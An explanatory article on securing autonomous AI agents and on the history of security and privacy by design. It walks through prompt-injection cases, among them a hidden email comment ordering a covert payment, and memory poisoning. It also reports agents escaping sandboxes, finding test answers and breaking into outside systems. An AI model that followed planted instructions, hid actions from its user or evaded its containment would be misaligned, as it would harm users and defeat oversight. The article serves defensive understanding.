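# Security by design, privacy by design and DevSecOps for autonomous AI agents

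## How an AI agent works and how it can be turned against its user

Security by design, privacy by design and DevSecOps are established approaches to building protection into software from the start. Security by design covers how well a product resists attack, privacy by design covers how it handles personal data, and DevSecOps covers the security checks a team runs continuously while writing, testing and releasing code. All three were developed for programs whose makers decide in advance what the program does and what it is for.

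An AI agent fits that description badly. It is a language model (a system trained to continue text, like the ones inside ChatGPT and Claude) connected to tools, and it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal that somebody gave it. Agents now write software, search the web, answer email and buy things. Specialists disagree about how much of the older practice still works for agents, and most of the disagreement comes from a few facts about how agents operate.

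### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for words or parts of words, and generates more tokens one at a time. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in ordinary software that carries out some of the instructions the model writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents use the same basic loop.

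Consider an assistant that can read its user's mailbox and make payments. The user asks it to go through the day's email and pay any invoice that is due.

1. The software assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.
2. The model generates a response. It may include a plan (list the messages, open them, pick out the invoices, pay them), and it ends in either a final answer or a tool call, meaning a request to run a function. Here the tool call is a request to list today's messages.
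3. The software runs the function. The model has no direct contact with the mailbox.
4. The software appends the result, a list of senders and subject lines, to the end of the prompt.
5. The model generates again from the longer prompt, and this time the output is a call to open the first message.

The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool, for example to say that it has paid three invoices. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and Codex resends the whole history each time. The prompt therefore grows towards the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. When the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that represents the history so far.

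An agent's closing message is often its least important output. Codex's main output is usually the code it has changed on the user's machine, and the email assistant's is the payments it makes. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but the email assistant has already sent the money by the time its user reads the summary.

### The software around the model

Engineers call the surrounding software the harness. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word for the tools, the management of the prompt and the environment in which actions run. By this definition, its coding product, Claude Code, is a harness with a Claude model inside it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides the tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something in the outside world. The email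 assistant has one of each, and this combination makes it both useful and risky.

Many agents also have a memory that outlasts a single task. It can be a simple text file, like the project notes that Anthropic's Claude Code loads at the start of every session, or a database from which the harness fetches past material that resembles the current request. An email assistant might store a list of regular suppliers and the day the user prefers to pay them.

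Connectors link the agent to outside services. Developers used to write a separate one for every pairing of application and data source. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered an open standard to replace them. Under the protocol (MCP), the owner of a service runs a server that offers data and functions, and any compatible AI application can connect to it as a client. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's development kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million in the same month a year earlier. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but few agent developers can now ignore the protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December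 2025.

An agent can also hand part of its work to sub-agents. Each sub-agent is another run of a model with its own prompt, and it returns a report to the main agent. The email assistant might give every attachment to a sub-agent that reads it and returns the amount, due date and account number.

### A hidden instruction in an email

Suppose the fourth message in the mailbox looks like a delivery notice, but its sender has put an instruction in a comment in the email's code. Mail programs do not display such comments, so the user would see only the delivery notice. The instruction is to transfer 900 euros to a certain account as part of the invoice run and to leave the transfer out of the summary.

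The harness fetches the message, including the comment, and appends it to the prompt. If the model's next output is a payment call with the attacker's account number, the harness runs the call, and the bank receives a properly authorised payment. The assistant then pays the genuine invoices, so the user has little reason to look closer.

This is prompt injection, in which text placed in something an agent reads, such as a web page, email or file, makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the milder example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV ordering the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. The post compares the model to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a privileged component that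 an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The sender of the delivery notice cannot make payments from the user's account, so the attack relies on the assistant's ability to make them.

According to David C, the trick works because a language model has no separate place for instructions and data. A database engine handles a command and a stored value differently, whereas a language model only ever predicts the "next token" from all the text so far. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the attacker's comment all arrive in one stream.

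Developers put markers around each part of that stream to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool results less authority than the user's words. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far these labels register inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different markers and trained simple classifiers to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. Then they gave the classifiers text written in the style of a user but marked as a tool result. In one model, the classifier put the probability that this was user text at 87.6% on average, and the probability that it was a tool result at 9.3%. The model had identified the text by its style, since the figures would have been near 0% and 100% if it had followed the markers.

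Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when measured confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest. The correlation could have other causes, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Even with better labels, an agent cannot tell from an instruction's wording alone whether to follow it. A genuine invoice, for example, contains an instruction to pay a sum to an account by a certain date. The agent should follow it if the user asked it to pay invoices, but only report it if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. For this reason, *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) argues that one cannot classify an injection without knowing the user's task and the system's policies. The sender also matters. In the paper's example, an emailed request for details of a company's stock market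 launch may be ordinary business from a colleague and an attack from anyone else.

Attackers can use subtler methods than a direct order to transfer money. Chang and colleagues describe conditional injections, such as an instruction in an invoice that applies only if the user later asks to pay it. Asking the agent to summarize the invoice would not trigger the attack. Kim and colleagues list an attack that needs no instruction, in which the attacker plants a false value, for example a wrong figure in a financial field, and the agent uses it as if it were correct.

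An attacker's text can also reach an agent through channels other than email. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can pass every check for malicious software and still load a poisoned description file into the prompt. The operator of a remote connector can also change how it works after the user has approved it. Sub-agents add another risk if the main agent trusts their reports more than raw tool results, since an attacker's text may have shaped those reports.

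An agent's memory can make the effects of a single successful attack last. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's app for Mac computers in which the app saved an instruction planted in a document or website to its memories. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text.

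### Three sources of harm

The payment assistant can lose money without an outside attack. Anthropic's engineers divide the security risks of agents into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside.

Users can be malicious or careless. An employee might tell the assistant to pay a friend's fake company, or to pay everything in the inbox without looking. Carelessness can also let an attacker in. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague an ordinary-looking email asking for help with running a prompt. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The colleague pasted it in, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt. The engineers remark that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. That seems right,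 and it makes the case hard to put in a single category.

A model can also do damage that nobody asked for. The payment assistant might mistake a reminder for a second invoice and pay the same bill twice. Such errors should become rarer as models improve, but Anthropic's engineers warn that more capable models are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal. They have seen Claude break out of an isolated environment to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

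The most serious case in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* happened at OpenAI, during internal training and evaluation with some of the models' safeguards switched off. Agents in supposedly separate runs communicated through a shared service for software packages and used it to get around network restrictions. While pursuing their test tasks, and without direction from an outside attacker, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

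There are also several kinds of outside attacker. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) distinguishes a stranger who talks to the agent directly, the author of a web page it reads, the supplier of a tampered plug-in, an insider with access to its configuration, and someone who has taken over a service it relies on. For the email assistant, the last could be someone who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox and sends a false invoice from the correct address.

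These origins are hard to tell apart after the agent has acted. The harness runs the same kind of call with the same credentials whether the user asked for a fraudulent payment, the model misread a reminder, or a hidden comment supplied the account number. Anthropic's engineers point out that when injected text steers an agent into stealing data, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

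### What sets agents apart from ordinary software

**Nobody defines an agent's tasks in advance.** The maker of a phone app knows roughly what the app will do, picks the permissions it needs from a set list and presents them to the user at installation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that with an agent "there is no app developer and there is no app", only a request in everyday language that can change as the work goes on. The email assistant may pay invoices on Monday and look for an old contract on Tuesday. It may also need more access partway through a task, for instance if an invoice refers to a purchase order in a shared folder that the user never mentioned.

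**Behaviour varies between runs.** A model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software normally draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, one run in 25 ended differently from the rest. Differences also compound, because each output becomes part of the prompt for every later step. Removing the randomness would not make an agent predictable enough for security, because a small change in the input can still produce a forbidden action.

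A hidden instruction that rarely works can go unnoticed in testing and still succeed when an attacker sends it widely. Suppose an instruction to make a payment works in one run out of 100. A tester who tries it 20 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it succeed, while an attacker who emails it to 500 such assistants can expect about five payments.

**The data an agent reads often contains useful instructions.** Agents learn how to use an unfamiliar service from its documentation, follow links from one page to the next, and take steps that a tool's reply calls for. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) gives the example of a password change in which a tool result contains an instruction to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. The unmodified model fetched the code and finished the job. A model trained to resist instructions in tool results stopped and asked the user for the code,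 although it had been told to complete the task without help.

An agent that ignored all content of this kind would be safe from the hidden comment but could not pay an invoice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a change in the model's behaviour does not show that a text is hostile, because legitimate evidence changes its behaviour too. Web browsers face a related problem with scripts that pages load while running, but a browser usually fetches each script from an explicit address. A sentence in a model's prompt has no such reliable mark of its source.

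## Security by design before AI agents

Security by design grew out of the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, whose users needed protection from one another. The designers of the Multics system put unusual effort into the problem, and in 1974 Jerome Saltzer, who worked on it, drew five design principles from its security features. A year later Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the list to eight in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", a tutorial that textbooks and practitioners still cite.

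### The eight principles of 1975

Nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered rules that make flaws rarer and less serious.

| Principle | Rule | Example in software |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protective parts of a system as small and simple as possible | A login program short enough for a reviewer to read from start to finish |
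| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | A new employee's account opens no shared folder until an administrator adds one |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object, each time | A banking site that checks who owns the account on every request, and not only at login |
| Open design | Keep keys and passwords secret, but do not rely on a secret design | The encryption standard AES, whose design anyone can read |
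| Separation of privilege | Require two independent conditions for a sensitive action | A code repository that accepts a change only after a second programmer approves it |
| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the access the job needs | The Unix command `sudo`, which lends administrator rights for one task instead of a whole session |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise the machinery that users share and all depend on | A browser that runs each website in its own process |
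| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy enough that people use it correctly by habit | A phone with a fingerprint lock, which its owner has little reason to switch off |

Ordinary use rarely exposes a security flaw, because ordinary users don't attempt forbidden things. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore wanted protective code that people could inspect line by line. The same reasoning favours denying access by default and listing who is allowed in. A mistake in that list usually locks out somebody who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of banned people lets somebody in and may go unnoticed for years.

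Complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. An email assistant struggles to meet this requirement because a hidden comment can trigger the same payment call as the user's own words. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat any of their eight principles as an absolute rule. A design that breaks one deserves careful review, but it may be fine.

The best-known later addition is defence in depth, which means building independent layers of security so that an attacker has to defeat several of them. In a 2000 brochure, the US military's Joint Staff compared this to a medieval castle, where an attacker met ditches, walls and towers one after another. An online shop, for example, might check what customers type, give its web pages a database account that cannot delete records, and raise an alarm when somebody exports a large amount of data. The Joint Staff also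 warned that repeating one method at every barrier, such as using two filters that look for the same suspicious words, may fail against varied attacks because the second filter adds little protection.

Smith (2012) compared the principles with current practice and found that least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism were still widely applied, but that widely used systems had largely abandoned the rest. Economy of mechanism lost out because companies sell new features, and each one adds complexity. Psychological acceptability often gave way to cost, and people kept struggling with passwords. Complete mediation suffered because firewalls, spam filters and antivirus programs each check only part of the traffic, and no single point has enough information to decide what to allow. Designers of defences for agents have since taken a new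 interest in complete mediation.

### Microsoft's production process

Design principles leave open who should check a product and when, and Microsoft worked out an answer after a run of embarrassing attacks on its software. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard, a security engineer, recalls spending two hours in December 2001 explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates and leaving him a copy of a book on writing secure code. In January 2002 Gates sent staff a memo that made security a company priority alongside privacy, reliability and business practices. Soon afterwards Microsoft ordered more than 11,000 Windows engineers to halt all development while it spent ten weeks on security.

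A halt on that scale was hard to repeat, so the company built the work into its normal schedule. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) began in July 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. As Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe it, the process adds security tasks to each phase of development:

1. Requirements: a central security team assigns the product an adviser, who stays with it until release.
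2. Design: the product team identifies its trusted computing base (the components that must work correctly for security to hold), records which parts of the software outsiders can reach, and models the threats.
3. Implementation: programmers follow coding standards and review each other's code. They also run tools that scan the code for known mistakes and "fuzzing" tools that feed it malformed input.
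4. Verification: the team reviews and tests the finished software again, including old code carried over from earlier versions.
5. Release: the central team conducts a Final Security Review, two to six months before the software is complete.
6. Support: the team deals with flaws that come to light after release.

Threat modelling is the part that engineers outside Microsoft borrowed most often. For example, a team might be building the component of an online shop that stores customers' addresses. It first lists the assets, here the addresses, and the interfaces through which anyone can reach them, such as the checkout page and the customer service screen. Then it works out what could go wrong at each interface and how likely that is. A customer might change a number in a URL and see somebody else's order. Finally, the team chooses a countermeasure, in this case checking on every request that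 the order belongs to the customer, and tells testers to concentrate on it.

All of this depends on knowing the product in advance. The team must be able to list its interfaces, and the software must change little between the final review and release.

Lipner and Howard summed up their goals as software that is secure by design, secure by default and secure in deployment, with open communication about flaws. Because some flaws will survive, "secure by default" means that a product should ship with rarely used features switched off and its programs running with minimal privileges.

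Microsoft reported that Windows Vista was on track for about 50% fewer vulnerabilities than Windows XP with its second service pack, even though Vista contained more code. The company made this count itself, early in Vista's life, and such counts depend on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. Lipner also pointed to tests by an outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, which showed a significant drop in the flaws that fuzzing could find. Together, the count and the tests make a real improvement likely, but they don't show which of the SDL's many steps produced it.

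### Separating code from data

A design change can sometimes block a whole type of attack, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The standard examples involve programs that treat data as instructions.

A buffer overflow occurs when a program does not check the length of its input and writes past the memory reserved for it. If the program reserves space for a 100-character name, a longer input spills into the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address where the program should continue once the current function ends. An attacker can therefore send a "name" that contains machine code, followed by a new address that points to that code. When the function ends, the processor jumps to that address and runs the attacker's code. A hacker known as Aleph One published detailed instructions in *Phrack* magazine in November 1996.

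Chip makers and operating system developers responded with non-executable memory. The operating system marks the regions that hold data, and the processor will not run anything stored there. AMD built the feature into its 64-bit chips in 2003, and Microsoft added support to Windows XP the following year. The overflow can still happen, but the planted code does not run, which ended the simplest attacks. Attackers adapted by overwriting the return address with the locations of useful fragments of the program's own code, which the processor can still run.

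Database attacks have a cleaner remedy. Many websites once built database commands by pasting a visitor's input into a template, which might produce this:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'anna'`

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name changes the command itself:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

If a program inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, the input `' OR '1'='1` can add a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A prepared statement prevents this. The program first sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE name = ?`, and the database fixes the command's structure. The program then sends the visitor's input separately, so the database looks for a user named `' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

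No string a visitor types can alter a command whose structure is already fixed, so the database does not have to recognise attacks. A filter that searches for suspicious characters does not guarantee this. David C's contrast between databases and language models is based on this difference, and researchers who want a similar guarantee for agents often start from it.

A placeholder in a prepared statement can stand for a value but not for a table name or any other part of the command. Prepared statements also protect only the queries that programmers write with them.

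### A duty for producers

By the 2020s the remedies for many common flaws were decades old, and products still shipped with the flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treated this as a problem of responsibility. In 2023 it published guidance with partner agencies in several countries, under the title *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. It sets out three principles for software manufacturers:

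- Take ownership of customers' security outcomes.
- Embrace "radical transparency and accountability".
- Build the organisational structure and leadership to achieve these goals, which means that senior executives answer for security.

Under the guidance, a break-in through a factory-set password counts as a product defect, and the maker should not blame the customer for leaving the password unchanged. CISA also wants products to include features such as multi-factor authentication (proof of identity beyond the password) and activity logs at no extra charge. Some vendors had reserved these for more expensive plans.

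In May 2024 CISA turned the guidance into a public pledge, which 68 companies signed at the start, according to Security Magazine's *CISA announces Secure by Design pledges from leading tech providers*. Four of its seven goals are wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords, a measurable reduction in at least one class of vulnerability, and more customers installing security updates. The other three concern how companies receive reports of flaws, record flaws publicly and help customers find evidence of an intrusion. Under CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, signing is voluntary and has no legal force, and a company that makes no progress on a goal is only encouraged to explain why. By June 2026 the pledge had 367 signers, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*.

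In The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, who helped lead the effort, said halfway through the first year that it had exceeded expectations. CISA's later data are less encouraging. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) summarises an August 2026 review of the two previous fiscal years, in which most compromises came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws. Of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, 41.5% belong to weakness types, such as injection and memory errors, that have appeared almost every year since 2019 on a list of the 25 most dangerous. The figure shows how little the overall pattern has changed, but it is a poor test of the pledge because the catalogue also covers old code and products from companies that did not sign.

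The US programme is still running in late 2026, but with less support. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) describes an agency still recovering from major workforce cuts in October. CISA still uses the Secure by Design name. *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a senior official linked the agency's July guidance on handling reports from security researchers to the initiative. But Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led the initiative together, have left. On 9 November they launched the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit with the same goal.

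### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, makes cybersecurity a condition for selling "products with digital elements" in the EU. The term covers most connected hardware and software, from baby monitors to operating systems.

The act's essential requirements start from a risk assessment based on the product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use. In light of that assessment, manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. Products must also prevent unauthorised access, process only the data they need, limit their external attack surface and allow security updates. Several of these duties make the 1975 principles legal requirements.

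Before selling a product, manufacturers must also assess its conformity with the rules and put the CE mark on it. After the sale, they must keep a list of its software components and fix vulnerabilities without delay. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now Live* (2026), this work must continue for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifespan if that is shorter.

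Most of the EU Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027. Only the reporting duty is already in force. It took effect on 11 September 2026 and also covers products sold before then. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The final report on an incident is generally due a month after the 72-hour notification. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements For Products* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

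Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that a newly discovered flaw has to be reported only if there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it. Software that customers reach only through a browser is also out of scope, because it does not count as a product with digital elements. On that reading, a coding agent installed on a laptop would be covered, but one available only on a web page would not.

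### Criticisms and replies

Critics have long complained that the principles are vague. *The Security Principles of Saltzer and Schroeder*, an online essay, uses least privilege as an example. Running a program as a normal user instead of an administrator applies the principle, but so does confining it to a sandbox or splitting it into smaller isolated parts. Two experts may therefore reach very different results. The Cyber Resilience Act is similarly vague because it requires a level of security "appropriate" to the risks.

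One reply is to ask for evidence. In July, two industry bodies, CIS and SAFECode (2026), released a guide that links each practice to documents and other products of the development process that an assessor can examine. SAFECode's executive director, Steve Lipner, helped create the SDL. The guide should make it easier to spot companies that do nothing, but it will help less in telling a good threat model from a bad one, since the assessor would find a document in either case.

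Cost is a stronger objection to security by design in some cases than in others. Removing memory errors often means rewriting large C and C++ programs in a safer language, which can take years. Lipner and Howard claimed that the benefits of the SDL at Microsoft, such as fewer patches and more satisfied customers, outweighed the costs, but few companies have Microsoft's resources. A CISA official compared the effort to car safety in the 1960s, when seatbelts and crumple zones saved more lives than responding to accidents did, but admitted that secure development in the official's earlier jobs had never been "easy, cheap, or perfect". Prepared statements add little expense to new code, yet SQL injection persists, so expense cannot fully explain why such flaws remain.

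Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, blame incentives. They argue that the market rewards speed and leaves the burden of staying safe to customers, who are least able to carry it. Voluntary pledges don't change this. Large buyers can press suppliers for proof of progress, and the European fines are meant to change the incentives for everyone else, but nobody can judge their effect on product design until 2028 at the earliest. Zabierek and Lord doubt that customers can rely on patching in the meantime, because AI systems are now finding flaws that have been in shipped code for years.

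## Privacy by design before AI agents

A database that is safe from intruders can still hold far more information about people than its owner needs. Privacy by design addresses this problem. It began with regulators who suspected that many computer systems did not need to identify their users.

### Keeping identity out of the system

In August 1995 the privacy commissioner's office in Ontario, Canada, and the Registratiekamer, then the Dutch data protection authority, published a joint report on "privacy-enhancing technologies", a term they coined. Its second volume, the Registratiekamer's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (1995), examined whether a typical system needs to know users' real identities to grant them rights, recognise them at login, check their requests, log what they do and bill them. It concluded that login, checking and logging never require a real identity, since a pseudonym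 works just as well. Granting rights and billing sometimes do, for example when a customer refuses to pay.

They proposed an "identity protector", a component that swaps the user's identity for a pseudonym and reverses the swap only under agreed conditions, such as fraud. They told designers to "minimize the identity domain", the part of the system in which the user's identity is known. One of their examples was a company telephone exchange that logs outgoing calls under a daily changing code instead of the employee's name. The company can still measure waiting times and charge each department for its calls.

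Ontario soon applied the idea to Highway 407, an electronic toll road. In *Privacy by Design*, Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's commissioner from 1997 to 2014, writes that the commissioner's office worked with the road's builders in 1997 to let drivers open anonymous accounts, which she describes as a world first. She also dates the phrase "privacy by design" to her work in the 1990s.

The two authorities' joint study *Intelligent Software Agents* (Borking, van Eck and Siepel, 1999) examined how consumers could keep their privacy while software agents acted for them. The agents of the 1990s did not use language models.

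### The seven foundational principles

Cavoukian formally launched the seven principles of privacy by design in 2009, as she recalls in an article for Standards University. In *The 7 Foundational Principles*, she links them to the fair information practices, an older set of rules on handling personal data. A smart electricity meter can illustrate each principle, because frequent readings reveal when a household is asleep or away.

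1. Proactive, not reactive: the organisation looks for privacy problems before they occur. The meter's maker works out what the readings reveal before it sells any meters.
2. Privacy as the default setting: people are protected even if they do nothing. The meter sends one total a month unless the household chooses to share more.
3. Privacy embedded into design: protection is part of how the product works, and not an extra. The meter adds up the readings itself, so the detailed ones never leave the house.
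4. Full functionality: privacy should not come at the expense of other legitimate goals. The supplier can still bill correctly, and it can plan its network from the combined use of a whole street.
5. End-to-end security: protection lasts from collection to destruction. The supplier encrypts the totals and deletes them once the time for disputing a bill has passed.
6. Visibility and transparency: outsiders can check that the system works as promised. The maker publishes a list of what the meter sends and lets an independent auditor test it.
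7. Respect for user privacy: the individual's interests come first. Households can see their own data, correct mistakes and withdraw their consent to any extra sharing.

The principles spread quickly among regulators. A later edition of Cavoukian's *Privacy by Design* reports that the world's data protection commissioners unanimously endorsed the approach in Jerusalem in October 2010. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission made privacy by design one of three recommended practices for protecting privacy online.

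The fourth principle is the hardest to accept. Cavoukian wants organisations to reject trade-offs between privacy and other goals as "often" unnecessary. The toll road supports her, since the operator collected its tolls without knowing who was driving. But a company that sells targeted advertising depends on detailed profiles, and collecting less data will often reduce its revenue. Cavoukian gives no rule for settling the trade-offs that are necessary.

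### The terms of European data protection law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) has applied since May 2018. A bookshop that sells online can illustrate its main concepts.

- **Controller:** the party that decides why and how personal data are processed. The bookshop is the controller for its customers' orders. People who handle data for purely personal or household reasons fall outside the regulation.
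- **Processor:** a party that processes data on the controller's behalf, such as the company that hosts the shop's website. It may act only on the controller's documented instructions. If it starts to decide the purposes and means itself, the law treats it as a controller.
- **Purpose limitation:** the controller must collect data for specified, explicit purposes and may not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge a new use, it considers, among other things, how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and what the new use could do to the people concerned. The shop may not sell delivery addresses to an insurer.
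- **Data minimisation:** the controller may process only the data it needs for the purpose. A customer who downloads an e-book need not give a home address.
- **Storage limitation:** the controller may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires.
- **Impact assessment:** before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must describe it and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out the safeguards. The bookshop would probably not need one, but a hospital group that handles patient records on a large scale would.

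Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis. Consent is one of six, and it counts only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The bookshop can usually rely on a different basis, which is that it needs the data to carry out its contract with the customer.

### The duty in Article 25

Article 25 of the GDPR made privacy by design a legal duty, under the name "data protection by design and by default". The main guide to it is *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities.

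Article 25 of the GDPR applies to controllers of any size, and a controller is also responsible for its processors. The regulation only "encourages" companies that just make software to take data protection into account. A shop that buys a customer database therefore has to assess the product and switch off any function that has no legal basis or does not fit the shop's purposes. The EDPB hopes that buyers will push software makers to improve, but a small shop has little influence over a large software company. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, puts its duties mainly on manufacturers.

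A controller must act while it is still deciding how to process the data, including when it chooses and buys software. The duty continues for as long as the processing does, and it covers systems older than the regulation. If the risks change, the controller must review its safeguards.

The article also requires controllers to take account of the "state of the art" and the cost. The EDPB interprets "state of the art" as a duty to keep up with the technology available on the market, so a safeguard that was adequate five years ago may no longer be enough. A controller may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but it can't use cost as a reason to break the data protection principles.

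"By default" refers to the settings that apply before anyone changes them. They must limit four things to what each purpose requires: how much data the controller collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that opens a patient's file only to the staff treating that patient and restricts access further after discharge and billing. The controller must also let people intervene before it makes their data available to an indefinite number of others.

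All this requires the controller to decide its purposes before it designs the processing. The EDPB lists this "predetermination" as a separate design element, and it has become a problem for regulators writing guidance on AI agents.

In November 2022, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €265 million for breaching Article 25 of the GDPR alone. Facebook had tools that matched phone numbers to profiles so that users could find people they knew. Outsiders fed in huge quantities of numbers and collected the matching profiles, and data on about 533 million users later appeared online. They did not have to break in, because the tools worked as Meta had built them and, by default, let anyone look up a user by phone number. The Commission found that Meta had failed to protect data both by design and by default.

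### Contextual integrity

Facebook's users had given the company their phone numbers, and many were happy for friends to find them that way. The harm came from where the numbers went next. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had described this kind of harm in 2004 in her theory of contextual integrity, which she developed in *Privacy in Context* (2010). In her view, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting.

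Nissenbaum describes an information flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms under which it is shared. When a patient tells a doctor about their depression in confidence, and the doctor tells a specialist who will treat it, both flows fit the norms of medicine. If the doctor instead tells the patient's employer, only the recipient has changed, but the flow is improper.

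Contextual integrity is based on what people in a setting are entitled to expect, rather than on the purposes a controller has specified, as in purpose limitation. Contextual integrity therefore also covers information that is not secret. For example, a neighbour may know when somebody leaves for work each morning, but a website would still be wrong to publish the times.

Critics object that norms can be unjust or out of date, and that a new technology may not have any yet. In response, Nissenbaum treats a break with established norms as a warning, then asks whether the new flow of information serves the aims of the setting better than the old one. A regulator with months to decide can reasonably do this, but a program needs a rule it can apply at once. Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum took a step toward such rules in 2006 by expressing norms in formal logic and using them to represent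 parts of US privacy laws on health, finance and children. Their method still needs a person to write down the norms first.

### Too vague to build from?

*Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), by Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz, is the best-known criticism of the seven principles. They argued that the principles do not tell engineers what to build, and that some are circular, explaining privacy by design as designing for privacy. A company could claim to follow all seven and still collect everything. Cavoukian's text mentions data minimisation only as one of several practices under the second principle, whereas Gürses and her co-authors wanted engineers to start with it.

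One of their cases was a road toll that depends on where and when people drive. The obvious design sends every car's location to the toll company. In their design, a box in the car works out the charges and sends only the total, along with a cryptographic commitment to each charge, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents the driver can't change. Roadside cameras photograph some cars, and the company asks their drivers to open the envelope for the time and place of the photo. A driver who left out the trip gets caught, while the company learns nothing about the other journeys.

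Lawyers have made similar complaints about Article 25, which names almost no technique except pseudonymisation. Lee Bygrave argued in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) that the article does not communicate clearly with engineers and gives them too little incentive. In *The Trouble with Article 25 and How to Fix It*, Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good trace part of the vagueness to a tension within the GDPR. Upholding people's rights over data a controller already holds requires different engineering from data minimisation, which is meant to stop the controller from getting the data at all. The EDPB defends the open wording, arguing that suitable measures depend on the processing, but it expects controllers to show that their measures work, for instance with figures on complaints or error rates.

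Jaap-Henk Hoepman's *Privacy Design Strategies* (2014) offers a more practical answer by breaking the legal requirements down into eight instructions. Four concern the data: minimise them, hide them from people who don't need them, separate them so that nobody holds a full profile, and aggregate them into less detailed form. The other four concern the organisation's dealings with people and regulators: inform people, give them control, enforce a privacy policy and demonstrate compliance. Engineers can look up known design patterns for each strategy and the technologies that implement each pattern. This meets much of the criticism, because a team can go through the list and check what it has done about each item. The list does not settle how far to go, so the team must still judge how little data the system can use and still serve its purpose.

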